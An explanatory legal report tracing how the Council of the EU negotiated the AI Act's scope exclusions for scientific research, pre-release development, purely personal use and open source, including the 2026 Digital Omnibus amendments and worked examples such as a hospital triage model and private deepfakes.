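# How the Council of the EU settled the AI Act's exclusions for research, personal use and open source

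## How the Act's scope works and how the Council negotiated it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of practices, imposes heavy duties on AI in sensitive fields such as hiring and policing, and places few requirements on most other software. The European Commission drafted it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the 27 member states meet, then had to agree on a single text.

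Article 2 sets out what the Act covers. Some of its paragraphs are scope exclusions, which describe things the Act does not apply to. Two of them exclude scientific research and development, and others exclude purely personal use by individuals and free and open-source AI, which anyone may use, change and pass on. Article 2 of the Commission's 2021 proposal had none of these exclusions. The Council and Parliament added them over the next three years.

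### Roles, trigger events and risk tiers

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products), or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. A deployer, called the "user" in the Commission's and Council's drafts, uses an AI system under its own authority. Article 2 of the final text, as the Council of the European Union printed it in 2024, also lists importers, distributors, manufacturers that sell AI with their products, representatives of foreign providers, and affected people in the EU. The Act also covers a Canadian provider that sells into the EU, and any provider or deployer abroad if somebody uses the system's output inside the EU.

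A provider's duties also depend on whether it has placed a system or model on the market or put a system into service. Placing on the market means first making a system or model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system and never sells it still puts it into service when it starts scoring customers. For providers of general-purpose models, Article 2(1) covers only placing on the market. Deployers' duties depend on their use of a system. Most of the argument over the research and open-source exclusions concerns these definitions, because a system that is "free" or "experimental" in the everyday sense can still be on the market in the legal sense.

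The duties of providers and deployers then depend on risk. Article 5 bans some practices outright, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. High-risk AI systems, those in a listed sensitive use or a regulated product, carry the heaviest duties short of a ban, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Article 50 requires transparency, such as disclosing chatbots and deepfakes. General-purpose models have separate rules, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers and deployers of systems outside all these tiers still have duties under Article 4 on the AI literacy of their staff.

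### Exclusion and relief

A scope exclusion removes all of this at once. If Article 2(6) covers a laboratory's AI system, the laboratory has no literacy duty, no documents to keep and no bans to observe under the Act. It does not need permission, because Article 2 sets up no procedure for claiming an exclusion, but it bears the risk of having misread the paragraph. Data protection law and other EU rules still apply.

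An AI system can be exempt from particular requirements and still fall within the Act's scope. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and added an example to Article 2. Under the new paragraph 13, the Commission can limit specific requirements for high-risk AI in certain regulated products where product law already protects people at least as well. The system remains high-risk, and its provider must meet every requirement that the Commission has not limited. Similarly, a provider is exempt from the high-risk requirements if it concludes that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk of harm. It must still document that assessment before release and register the system in an EU database.

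The distinction between exclusion and relief is not entirely clear. Article 2(10) exempts private individuals from a deployer's duties, but the provider of the same system remains fully bound. Article 2(12), on open source, has such wide exceptions that developers need to know the risk tiers before relying on it.

### From the proposal to the general approach

The Commission published its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council's Telecom Working Party, a group of national officials, worked through it article by article. The Presidency, which rotates among member states every six months, chairs these meetings and drafts the compromises. Portugal opened the discussion that spring and Slovenia took over in July.

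Slovenia described its half-year presidency in a progress report dated 22 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Most of the Council's papers on the Act share that title, so they are best told apart by date. Over eight meetings, the Commission presented the whole proposal to the working party. Telecom ministers, meeting informally on 15 October, supported the general approach to regulating AI but named scope among the points that needed more work. Slovenia had meanwhile asked for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 member states sent them. It used these comments and the discussions to draft a partial compromise covering Articles 1 to 7 and three annexes. The draft excluded national security, which Slovenia presented as the main change to the scope. It also excluded AI systems used solely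 for research and development.

France redrafted the rest and presented the first complete compromise on 17 June 2022. Czechia then prepared a second, third and fourth version, with written comments from the other governments, before settling on a final one. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, unanimously agreed to that text on 18 November and sent it to the ministers unchanged. Its cover note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), lists an exclusion that Slovenia's report had not mentioned, which exempts people using AI for non-professional purposes from all obligations except the transparency duties. On 6 December 2022 the ministers unanimously adopted the text as the general approach, the Council's agreed negotiating position.

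### The trilogues

Parliament confirmed its position on 14 June 2023, and negotiations began the same day. They took place in trilogues, which are meetings between negotiators from the Council, Parliament and the Commission. The Council Presidency represents all the member states in these meetings, within a mandate from Coreper. Sweden held the Presidency for the first trilogue, where the institutions did little more than set out their priorities. Spain held it for the other four, on 18 July, 2–3 October, 24 October and 6–8 December.

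Between these meetings, officials worked on the four-column document, a table that sets the three institutions' texts beside a draft agreement. Green rows were provisionally agreed, yellow rows were still subject to final checks by Parliament, and red rows had to wait for decisions on larger political questions.

Scope was up for decision in October. Spain's preparatory note of 25 September, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), marks the clauses on research and personal use in yellow and the one on open source in red. Spain asked the other governments whether they could accept Parliament's open-source exclusion, given that it would not apply to high-risk systems. The October talks on scope ended without agreement. Spain's agenda for the last trilogue, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation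 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) of 24 November, listed twelve political topics. Research, personal use and open source were no longer separate political topics, and the only scope exclusion listed was national security, which had taken most of the Council's attention on Article 2.

The negotiators closed the deal in December, and officials spent January aligning the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles) with the agreed text. Belgium, which held the Presidency by then, sent a note to Coreper on 26 January, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). National security is again the only exclusion mentioned in its short summary of the changes to the scope. Coreper endorsed the text on 2 February 2024, according to DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news item. Parliament approved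 it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and European Sources Online dates the signature to 13 June and publication to 12 July.

### What the record shows about national positions

Evidence of which government wanted which exclusion is scattered across the written comments of autumn 2021, later working papers, the Presidency's notes to Coreper, and press reports. The 2021 comments are the most direct, because each came from a single government and they covered the first 29 articles, including Article 2. But nine of the 27 member states are missing from that round, and the others were responding to the Commission's proposal before seeing any of the clauses that later became the exclusions.

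The Presidency's notes are less helpful on this point. Slovenia wrote of "many delegations" and "several Member States" but attributed no position to a named country. Spain wrote in September 2023 that it had addressed "most concerns expressed by the delegations", without saying whose concerns these were or which ones it had left out. Much of the work was also done in private. Spain counted ten technical meetings with Parliament between the July trilogue and late September, and six more between the October trilogues and late November, along with "numerous informal contacts". Its cover notes give the results of these meetings but not the exchanges. Many of the papers were also marked LIMITE, the Council's label for restricted circulation, so outsiders could not follow the drafting as it happened.

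Unanimity shows only that all 27 governments could accept the general approach, not that any particular one wanted the clause on research or on personal use. The papers are good evidence of when a wording changed and which institution proposed it. They offer little evidence of which government pushed for the change or why, so a claim about a country's motives needs support from its own comments or from reporting at the time.

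### The four paragraphs from draft to law

The table paraphrases each version of Article 2. The drafts come from the Council of the European Union's four-column document of September 2023, and the final wording comes from the 2024 text.

| Exclusion | Commission's proposal (2021) | General approach (2022) | Parliament's text (2023) | Final paragraph (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems made for science | No clause | 2(5a): AI systems, and their output, "specifically developed" and put into service only for scientific research and development | No clause | 2(6): the same, extended to AI models |
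| Research before release | No clause | 2(5b): any research and development activity on AI systems | 2(5d): research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, if it respects fundamental rights and EU law; not real-world testing; Commission may adopt further rules to prevent abuse | 2(8): research, testing and development on systems or models before they reach the market or go into service; EU law still binds it; not real-world testing |
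| Personal use | No clause | 2(5c): duties of individuals using AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity, except the transparency duties | No clause | 2(10): duties of individual deployers in such an activity, with no exception for transparency |
| Open source | No clause | No clause | 2(5e): AI components under free and open-source licences, unless a provider brings them out as part of a system that is high-risk or falls under the bans or transparency duties; not foundation models | 2(12): AI systems under such licences, unless they reach the market or go into service as high-risk or under Article 5 or 50 |

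The Council and Parliament used the same draft numbers for different clauses. The Council's 2(5c) is the personal-use exclusion, while Parliament's concerns workers' rights. In the draft agreement in the fourth column, personal use is at 2(5d) and open source at 2(5f). Later renumbering produced the even-numbered paragraphs of the final Act and turned Article 52, on transparency, into Article 50.

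### What applies in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The original timetable, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), ran from 2 February 2025 to 2 August 2027. The opening chapter, which contains Article 2 and the definitions, has applied since 2 February 2025, as have the original bans. The duties on general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content.

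The main high-risk duties, which are the largest set of obligations an exclusion could lift, are not yet in force. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Those two dates come from the 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission published the proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a broader package on digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, and Coreper confirmed it a week later, according to a 2026 paper from the Council of the European Union on the proposal. Parliament voted on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. It is not a general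 pause, because it gives companies no extra time to comply with the bans or the general-purpose model duties that already applied, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

The Omnibus did not change the text of any of the four paragraphs. In Article 2, it replaces paragraph 2, on products under sectoral law, and paragraph 7, on data protection, and adds paragraph 13. But the open-source exclusion has become slightly narrower in effect, because Article 2(12) does not cover systems that fall under Article 5, and the European Union has added two bans to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

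## Scientific research and development

The Act excludes research in two ways. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and put into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on any AI system or model, even a commercial one, until it is released.

### What governments asked for in 2021

The Commission's 2021 proposal protected research in only one sentence, at the end of recital 16, which explained the ban on manipulative AI. According to that sentence, the ban should not stifle legitimate research on manipulative systems if the research followed recognised ethical standards and did not expose people to harm. The recital concerned only that ban, and recitals help to interpret articles but cannot create exemptions.

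The Council of the EU's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (18 November 2021) collects 17 governments' comments on the proposal. In comments on Articles 1 and 2, eight governments asked for a research exclusion or at least for clarity. Czechia proposed adding the sentence "This Regulation shall not apply to research activities in relation to AI." Belgium proposed almost the same words, saying that research was already outside the scope and the text should make this explicit. Both wanted to delete the sentence in recital 16, which Czechia thought would cause confusion alongside a general exclusion.

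Sweden's draft excluded research only if it was "for legitimate purposes" and followed recognised ethical standards. Sweden wanted this to include research on systems that nobody would want to use. It also asked how the Act would fit with existing ethical review, and doubted that the proposal was compatible with Swedish law when a university develops an AI system. Spain wanted to protect systems developed and put into service for research, unless they were about to go on the market. Poland suggested an exclusion for systems developed only for science, or failing that a recital, but was unsure whether the bans and transparency duties should still apply. Finland and Slovakia asked for clarity. Slovakia pointed out that many AI systems keep changing, so their development does not stop at a fixed point.

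Portugal instead recommended that the definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service" specifically exclude the use of AI systems for internal research and development. Researchers regularly upload models to public repositories, and Portugal feared that the Act would treat them, or the repositories' operators, as regulated companies. Malta was more cautious. It was willing to let developers explore even banned technology, but only in a controlled environment such as a regulatory sandbox (a testing programme that a regulator supervises), and with documentation of why the work was needed.

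The Czech and Belgian wording would have fully excluded research meant to lead to a product, while Poland's would have kept it under the Act.

### From Slovenia's proviso to a blanket exemption

Slovenia took a position between these positions. Its compromise text, which the Austrian Parliament (2021) lists under 29 November 2021, added both clauses to Article 2. The science clause excluded systems made solely for scientific research and development, and their output. The activity clause excluded research and development on AI only if it did not lead to a system being placed on the market or put into service. In its progress report to the Council of the European Union, Slovenia described the exclusion of research systems as a clarification, which fits Belgium's view that research had never been covered.

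The proviso in the activity clause was awkward to apply, because a team cannot know at the start of a project whether it will lead to a product. If the project did lead to one, the Act could turn out to have applied to the team's earlier work too.

The second compromise text, which Czechia drafted in 2022, kept the proviso in its recital 12ab. The recital began with freedom of science and the exclusion of purely scientific systems, then applied the Act to providers' product-oriented research "insofar as such research leads to or entails" a release. Neither Bulgaria nor Poland commented on this recital in their replies, which appear in two Council of the EU working papers of 5 September 2022, both titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The compromise text also deleted the research sentence from recital 16, as Czechia and Belgium had asked a year earlier.

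In the general approach of December 2022, the activity clause no longer had the proviso. The Act would not apply to "any research and development activity regarding AI systems", with no end point or conditions. Read literally, this would have covered a company's experiments on a system its customers were already using, although the system itself would have remained under the Act. The wording is close to what Czechia proposed in 2021, and Czechia held the Presidency when the proviso was removed. That does not prove that Czechia pushed for the change, because a Presidency drafts from all the governments' comments.

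### The bargain with Parliament

Parliament's text had no specific exclusion for science. Its exclusion for research activities covered only work done before an AI system's release that respected fundamental rights and EU law, and it did not cover real-world testing. Parliament also wanted the Commission to have power to adopt further rules against abuse of the exclusion, and a new AI Office to issue guidance on the governance of research.

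The first draft agreement, in the Council of the European Union's four-column document of 25 September 2023, contained only the science clause, with Parliament's condition on fundamental rights and EU law attached. The draft-agreement column was blank beside both the Council's and Parliament's versions of the activity clause. Had that draft become law, universities would have had an exclusion with a new condition, and commercial developers would have had no explicit exclusion for work before release.

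Two months later, the Council of the European Union's document of 24 November extended the science clause to models as well as systems and dropped the condition. It also restored the activity clause, under the Council's number and with the note "Text Origin: Council Mandate", although most of the wording was Parliament's. The clause covered research, testing and development before release, but not real-world testing. Parliament's separate row was empty, which removed the Commission's power to adopt further rules and the guidance from the AI Office.

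The negotiators also changed how the activity clause refers to other law. Parliament had excluded research "provided that" it respected fundamental rights and EU law, so a laboratory that broke data protection law might also have lost its exclusion from the AI Act. The November text made compliance with EU law a separate requirement after a semicolon, and the final Article 2(8) puts it in its own sentence. On the natural reading, such a laboratory is liable for the data protection breach but keeps its exclusion. The clause no longer mentions fundamental rights explicitly, although they remain part of EU law.

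The Council therefore won the science clause in full, and Parliament won the two main limits on the activity clause. Spain did not treat this as a large concession. It marked the rows green and told the ambassadors that the green text fell within the Council mandate they had revised that year. None of the six questions it asked them in that note concerned the research exclusions.

### What counts as a scientific system

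Recital 25 of the final Act explains both clauses. It gives freedom of science as a reason for the science clause, but the clause is narrow. The AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the law, reproduces the recital in full.

The first limit on the science clause is that it covers only systems developed specifically for research. A laboratory that buys a general statistics package with AI features cannot rely on it, even if the laboratory uses the package only for experiments. Under recital 25, "any other AI system" that researchers use in their work remains subject to the Act. This often makes little practical difference, because most laboratory software is not high-risk and so carries few duties.

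Research must also be the system's sole purpose. A university admissions office that uses a system to rank applicants cannot claim the exclusion just because a sociologist is studying the rankings. A system that starts as a pure research tool no longer qualifies once it gains a practical use.

The hardest word to interpret is "scientific", which the Act does not define. The better reading is that a company can do scientific research, but developing its next product does not qualify just because the work is technically advanced. Recital 25 deals with "product-oriented" research separately and excludes it from the Act only until release, which would have little purpose if all corporate product development were scientific. A company could still argue for the meaning used in EU data protection law, which takes a broad view of scientific research that includes applied and privately funded work.

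The science clause also fits models badly, because it covers models "put into service" for research, while the Act defines putting into service only for systems. The negotiators added models to a sentence that the Council had written for systems, without changing the verb.

### When the activity clause ends

The activity clause is easier for a company to use because the work does not have to be scientific. A start-up can train a recruitment system, test it on old applications and discard it without any duties under the Act. The exclusion ends once the start-up sells the system or uses it to select its own staff.

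Releasing a system can make records of the earlier work necessary, though it does not make that work unlawful. The provider of a high-risk system must document how the system was trained and show that the data were suitable. A developer that kept no records during the excluded phase may have to reconstruct them or retrain the system. Slovakia's point about constant change also applies here. Work on an unreleased successor can be excluded while the current version is covered by the Act, but the two are hard to separate when a system is updated every week.

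The definition of general-purpose AI models contains a further exclusion. A Council draft of 28 November 2023 stated that research, development and prototyping before release "are not covered". The final definition leaves out models used for those activities before they reach the market, so an unreleased prototype, however capable, is not legally a general-purpose AI model.

The definition's exclusion of models before release does not fit well with the rules on systemic risk. A model crosses the computing threshold during training, before it is released. The November draft gave providers two weeks to notify the Commission after meeting the criteria, and under the final Act the two weeks can start earlier, when a provider learns that its model will meet them. Applied strictly, the definition would postpone notification until release. One way to reconcile the rules is to treat notification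 as an early duty for models that the developer intends to release.

### Testing in real-world conditions

The activity clause does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The Council and Parliament disagreed over whether developers should be able to run such trials with high-risk systems outside regulatory sandboxes. The Council's general approach allowed these trials, while Parliament's text had no equivalent provision.

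Under the Council's original terms, a developer would send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and could begin testing if the authority did not object within 30 days. Testing could last up to 12 months. Participants had to give informed consent, with an exception for some police tests, and it had to be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

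Spain thought a deal with Parliament would need stricter terms, and in a Council of the European Union note of 17 October 2023 it asked the other governments whether they could accept them. The authority would have to approve the trial, although 45 days of silence would count as approval. The limit would fall to six months, with one extension of up to six more if the developer notified the authority and explained why. People who withdrew could have their data deleted, and authorities could carry out unannounced inspections. By late November, Spain had added a safeguard for police tests that would be impossible if consent had to be sought. Such a test would not be allowed to affect the person negatively, and the developer would have to delete the data afterwards.

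The final Article 60 keeps the six-month limit on trials and the single extension, but shortens to 30 days the period after which an authority's silence counts as approval. National law can rule out this tacit approval. A trial does not count as release if it meets all the conditions; otherwise it may count as putting the system into service, which would make the full set of duties apply.

The restriction on testing appears only in the activity clause. A psychologist who builds a system purely to study how people react to it and tests it on volunteers can still rely on the science clause. Research ethics rules and data protection law still apply to the study. A company trial meant to prepare a product for sale cannot rely on the science clause, because research is not its sole purpose.

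Testing came up again in the Digital Omnibus negotiations. The Cypriot Presidency's third draft, dated 5 March 2026, included safeguards for real-life testing, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act*.

### A triage model from study to hospital

Suppose a university team trains a model on old hospital records to rank emergency patients by urgency, then compares its rankings with what doctors decided at the time. Both the science clause and the activity clause cover this work. The team still needs a lawful basis for using the patients' data.

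The team then publishes its paper and posts the model online for free. This is probably not placing on the market, because a university that shares its results is not normally engaged in commercial activity. That could change if the team posts the model to attract customers for a company it is about to found. The team's description of the model also matters, because research is no longer the sole purpose if the team uses the download page to invite hospitals to use the model on patients. An open licence raises separate questions under Article 2(12).

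A spin-off company takes the model, retrains it and builds software around it. The science clause no longer applies because the aim is now commercial. The activity clause covers the company's work in the office but not a trial of the software in a working emergency department. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company needs a testing plan and approval under Article 60 for the trial. Medical device law may impose its own requirements.

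If the trial goes well and the company sells the software, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and the hospital becomes its deployer. The university does not become a provider just because the system contains its model. But the company has to document how the model was trained, including what the university did, so the company would be wise to ask for the university's training records when it takes over the model.

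The hospital could also use the university's model directly, without going through the company. If it runs the model under its own name to decide who sees a doctor first, it has put a system into service for its own use, even though the model came from a study.

### Companies' internal use of their own models

AI developers often use a new model themselves before selling it, for instance to write code or run experiments for the next model. It is disputed whether the research clauses cover this internal use.

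The argument that the Act applies starts from the definition of putting into service, which includes supply for the provider's own use. On this reading, a company puts a coding agent into service when its engineers start to rely on it, and the activity clause then stops applying. The science clause does not exempt the agent either, because the company's purpose is at least partly commercial. For models, supporters of this reading can cite recital 97, under which a provider's own model counts as placed on the market if the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from development, and not only from release and use.

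The opposing reading relies on Article 2(1), which covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place a model on the market. A company that gives a model to its own staff has not supplied it to anyone else. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and an unreleased model that helps design its successor fits that description. On this view, recital 97 cannot widen the articles, and the duty to address development risks applies only to companies whose models meet the legal definition of a general-purpose model.

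The drafting history gives some support to both sides. Portugal asked in 2021 for definitions that excluded internal research use, but the final definition of putting into service has no such exception, which favours applying the Act to systems. The definition of a general-purpose model did gain an exception for research before release, which favours the companies on models. The case for applying the model duties is therefore strongest for ordinary business use, such as an unreleased model that answers customers' questions behind the scenes, and weakest for a model that the company uses only for AI research.

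The distinction between systems and models matters because the duties on systems would change little in a typical AI company. An internal coding agent is not on the high-risk list, so the company would mainly have to observe the bans and train its staff. The duties to evaluate systemic risk, report serious incidents and protect against theft apply to models. If the companies' reading is right, a developer can use its most capable model internally for AI research for months before those duties begin.

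### Medicines, medical devices and the promised guidance

The limits are also unclear in medical research, where the product is often something other than AI. A drug company may use AI to choose molecules, design a trial or analyse its results. The activity clause covers research on AI systems, so it does not cover research on a drug that merely uses AI. The company has to rely on the science clause and show that the tool was made specifically for research and that the company's work is scientific even though it hopes to sell the drug. There is a good argument that the work is scientific, since recital 25 uses "product-oriented" for research on AI systems and models, not on medicines. But the text does not settle the question, which becomes harder when the same tool later helps to monitor patients or control manufacturing.

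Device makers' AI is often part of the product, so the activity clause covers the early work. But they have to decide when laboratory testing becomes a real-world trial and which law then governs the trial.

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it promised guidelines on how Articles 2(6) and 2(8) apply in practice, including to pre-clinical research and to product development for medicines and medical devices. Such guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what "scientific" means.

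## Purely personal use

Article 2(10) exempts individuals from a deployer's duties when they use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". Someone who makes a comic video of a friend with an image generator has no duties under the Act, but the company that supplies the generator still has all of its duties. The Council's negotiating position would have required the person who made the video to disclose that it was artificial. The negotiators dropped this requirement in autumn 2023, and the Presidency gave no reason when it presented the new text.

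### From the definition of "user" to Article 2

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded personal use through its definition of "user". The definition did not cover anyone using AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity", according to the text reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (24 November 2023). Private individuals using AI this way therefore had none of a user's duties, including the duty to disclose deepfakes.

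The Council removed the exception from the definition and put an exemption in Article 29(7), part of the article on users of high-risk systems. It still expected private individuals to comply with the transparency duties. The cover note to the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (23 September 2022) asked member states to keep penalties for non-professional users proportionate, for example when they breached Article 52.

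Finland wanted a broader exemption. In the Council of the EU's *FI comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022), dated 4 October, it proposed excluding all use of AI by individuals "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", a phrase taken from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Finland argued that private individuals should not face burdensome requirements or harsh fines. It also wanted to restore the exception to the definition of "user", and suggested that "deployer" might be a better term.

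Two weeks later, the Czech Presidency met part of this request. The Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022) deleted Article 29(7) and added Article 2(8), which exempted private individuals from users' obligations except the transparency duties. Finland's wording would have removed those duties too. The timing suggests Finland influenced the move to Article 2, but the Presidency was also drawing on other governments' comments and bilateral talks.

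Under the same draft, the duty to disclose deepfakes was not to impede freedom of the arts, particularly in evidently creative, satirical or fictional work, which would have helped people who make parodies at home. But the draft also added breaches of the transparency duties to the list of infringements that carry fines, correcting an omission in the third text. The general approach of December 2022 continued to apply the transparency duties to private individuals.

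### How the transparency exception disappeared

Parliament's position was closer to the Commission's and less strict than the Council's. It changed "user" to "deployer" but left the exception for personal use in the definition, so private individuals would have had no transparency duties under its text.

The draft agreement in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) of 25 September kept the Council's condition, "except Article 52", in a row marked yellow. In the Council's table of 24 November, the row was green and the words were gone, although the table still listed the Council's mandate as the origin of the text.

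Spain's cover note to the November table did not mention the change. It treated the green rows as within the Council's mandate, although the Council's own summary of the general approach had said that the transparency duties would remain. Spain did not ask the ambassadors whether governments would give up these duties, either in its September questions on scope or in any of its questions in the November note.

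A likely explanation is that the negotiators deleted "except Article 52" to make the clause consistent with the definition of "deployer". The November table shows that they had agreed to keep the exception for personal use in that definition. The duty to disclose deepfakes falls on deployers, so a clause preserving that duty for people who were not deployers would have made little sense. The negotiators may also have decided that ordinary people should not have to label their videos.

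### Two provisions for one exemption

The final Act has both the exception in the definition of "deployer" and the exclusion in Article 2. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*, a person using AI in a personal non-professional activity is not a deployer. Article 2(10), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts "deployers who are natural persons" from their obligations when they use AI in a purely personal non-professional activity. Read literally, Article 2(10) exempts nobody, because the people it describes are not deployers.

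Article 2(10) and the definition of deployer largely duplicate each other, but only Article 2(10) contains the word "purely". This could matter for someone who makes videos mainly for fun and occasionally uses them to promote a business. That person's use is not purely personal, but they could argue that it is personal enough to fall outside the definition of deployer. It is better to read both provisions as requiring purely personal use, since "purely" would otherwise have no effect.

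Under either provision, the provider of a high-risk product for the home must still meet the high-risk requirements, even if every customer is a private individual. An individual who builds a system and puts it into service for their own use can also be a provider, and may still have a provider's duties because Article 2(10) lifts only those of deployers.

### Three borderline users

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list personal non-professional activity among the exclusions from the Act's scope. Since the guidelines concern the bans in Article 5, this implies that the exclusion can lift a ban on using a system as well as a duty to disclose. The guidelines are not binding, and they require case-by-case assessment of how Article 5 applies.

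Suppose a woman makes a deepfake of her brother singing opera and sends it to a few friends. This is purely personal use because she earns nothing from it and shares it only within her private circle, so she does not have to disclose that the video is artificial. If she posts it publicly, it is less certain that she is exempt, even if she still earns nothing.

Someone who earns a regular income from deepfake videos is acting professionally, even without a registered business. They are therefore a deployer and must disclose that the videos are artificial. If the videos are evidently satirical or artistic, the disclosure can be made in a way that does not spoil the work. A single small payment for a video made as a joke would be a harder case, because the Act sets no income threshold.

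A landlord who asks a chatbot to rank applicants for a flat is using AI to earn income, so the exclusion probably does not apply, even if the landlord owns only one flat. Someone choosing a lodger for their own home has a better argument for the exclusion, because they are also deciding whom to live with.

Losing the exclusion may not create many duties for the landlord. The high-risk list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, but not tenant screening as such. If the landlord turns a general chatbot into a credit-scoring tool, Article 25 could make the landlord the provider of a high-risk system, although a few typed questions would probably not be enough. The ban on social scoring already applies, including to private actors. A landlord could breach it by scoring applicants on their past social behaviour in unrelated settings and rejecting those with low scores.

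### The household exemption in data protection law

The GDPR does not apply when an individual processes personal data in a "purely personal or household activity". Under its Recital 18, such activity has no connection to professional or commercial work, and companies that provide the means for private processing remain covered, much as AI providers do under the AI Act.

The Court of Justice of the EU has read the household exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer in a Swedish parish published information about her colleagues on a website. The Court held that the exemption did not cover publication to an indefinite number of people on the internet. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner installed a security camera that also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. The Court held that filming a public space was not purely personal, even though he was protecting his family.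 In *Buivids* (2019), the Court refused the exemption to a man who filmed police officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube. All three cases arose under the GDPR's predecessor, which used the same wording for the exemption.

None of these people had to be running a business to lose the exemption. If the Court applied the same approach to the AI Act, someone who posted a deepfake publicly without being paid would be a deployer and would have to disclose that it was a deepfake. The word "purely" supports that reading. The Commission's 2021 definition did not include it, but Finland's GDPR-based proposal did, as did the clause the Council adopted two months later.

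The AI Act's exclusion can also be read more broadly. The Council did not adopt Finland's reference to household activity, and the phrase "personal non-professional" suggests a contrast with work rather than with public use. The definition of deployer also omits the word "purely". The stricter reading would better serve the disclosure duty, because a public deepfake can deceive far more people than one sent to friends, but the wording allows either reading.

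### Private deepfakes without labels

One objection to Article 2(10) is that it lets private individuals make convincing deepfakes without disclosing that they are fake. A video sent to a school's group chat can humiliate a pupil as badly as one made by a professional. The Council's original condition would have required the video's maker, at least on paper, to disclose that it was fake.

One reply is that the video should be marked anyway, because Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form, whoever uses the system. The December 2026 deadline for older systems was a compromise. According to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), Parliament had wanted 2 November 2026 and the Council 2 February 2027.

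Machine-readable marking only partly replaces a person's own disclosure. A viewer may not see the mark unless an app detects it and displays a warning. Copying or re-recording a video can remove some kinds of mark, and some toolmakers will not comply.

Other laws can still apply to a private deepfake. If its maker posts it publicly, the household exemption from data protection law may not cover them. National laws on defamation, harassment and the right to one's image may give the person shown a claim. These laws usually address harm after it happens, while a label is meant to prevent deception.

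### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal did not include these bans. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council put both into its March 2026 negotiating mandate, while Parliament proposed its own ban on non-consensual intimate content. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarises the new rules as forbidding people to sell, supply or use such systems.

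The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explain what the bans mean for providers and deployers. A provider may not release a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produces it. A deployer breaks the ban by using any AI system to produce the material, even if the system is lawful and the deployer has to get around its safeguards. Generating it by accident does not break the ban.

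The recitals do not mention private users, and the Omnibus left Article 2(10) unchanged. Read literally, the Act does not treat a man who secretly makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague for his own use as a deployer, so the ban on use does not apply to him. This result would be difficult to avoid by arguing that a ban is different from an obligation, because the recitals describe the bans in terms of "providers' and deployers' obligations".

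One can still argue that his conduct is not purely personal, because it violates another person's privacy and dignity. Getting around an app's safeguards to undress someone in a photograph is also something private individuals are likely to do, so exempting them would leave out much of the behaviour the recitals describe. This argument is strongest when the man publishes the image, because *Lindqvist* and *Buivids* then support it. It is weaker when he keeps the image to himself, because no provision of the amended Act expressly removes the exclusion for private users.

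Criminal law can apply whether or not the man is a deployer. The European Parliament and Council of the EU state in the recitals that the bans do not prevent prosecution under other laws. Under a 2024 EU directive, member states must criminalise certain non-consensual sharing of intimate deepfakes by June 2027. EU criminal law on child sexual abuse material also applies to individuals. If a court treated a private user as a deployer, the member state would have to avoid punishing the same conduct twice where both penalties were criminal in nature.

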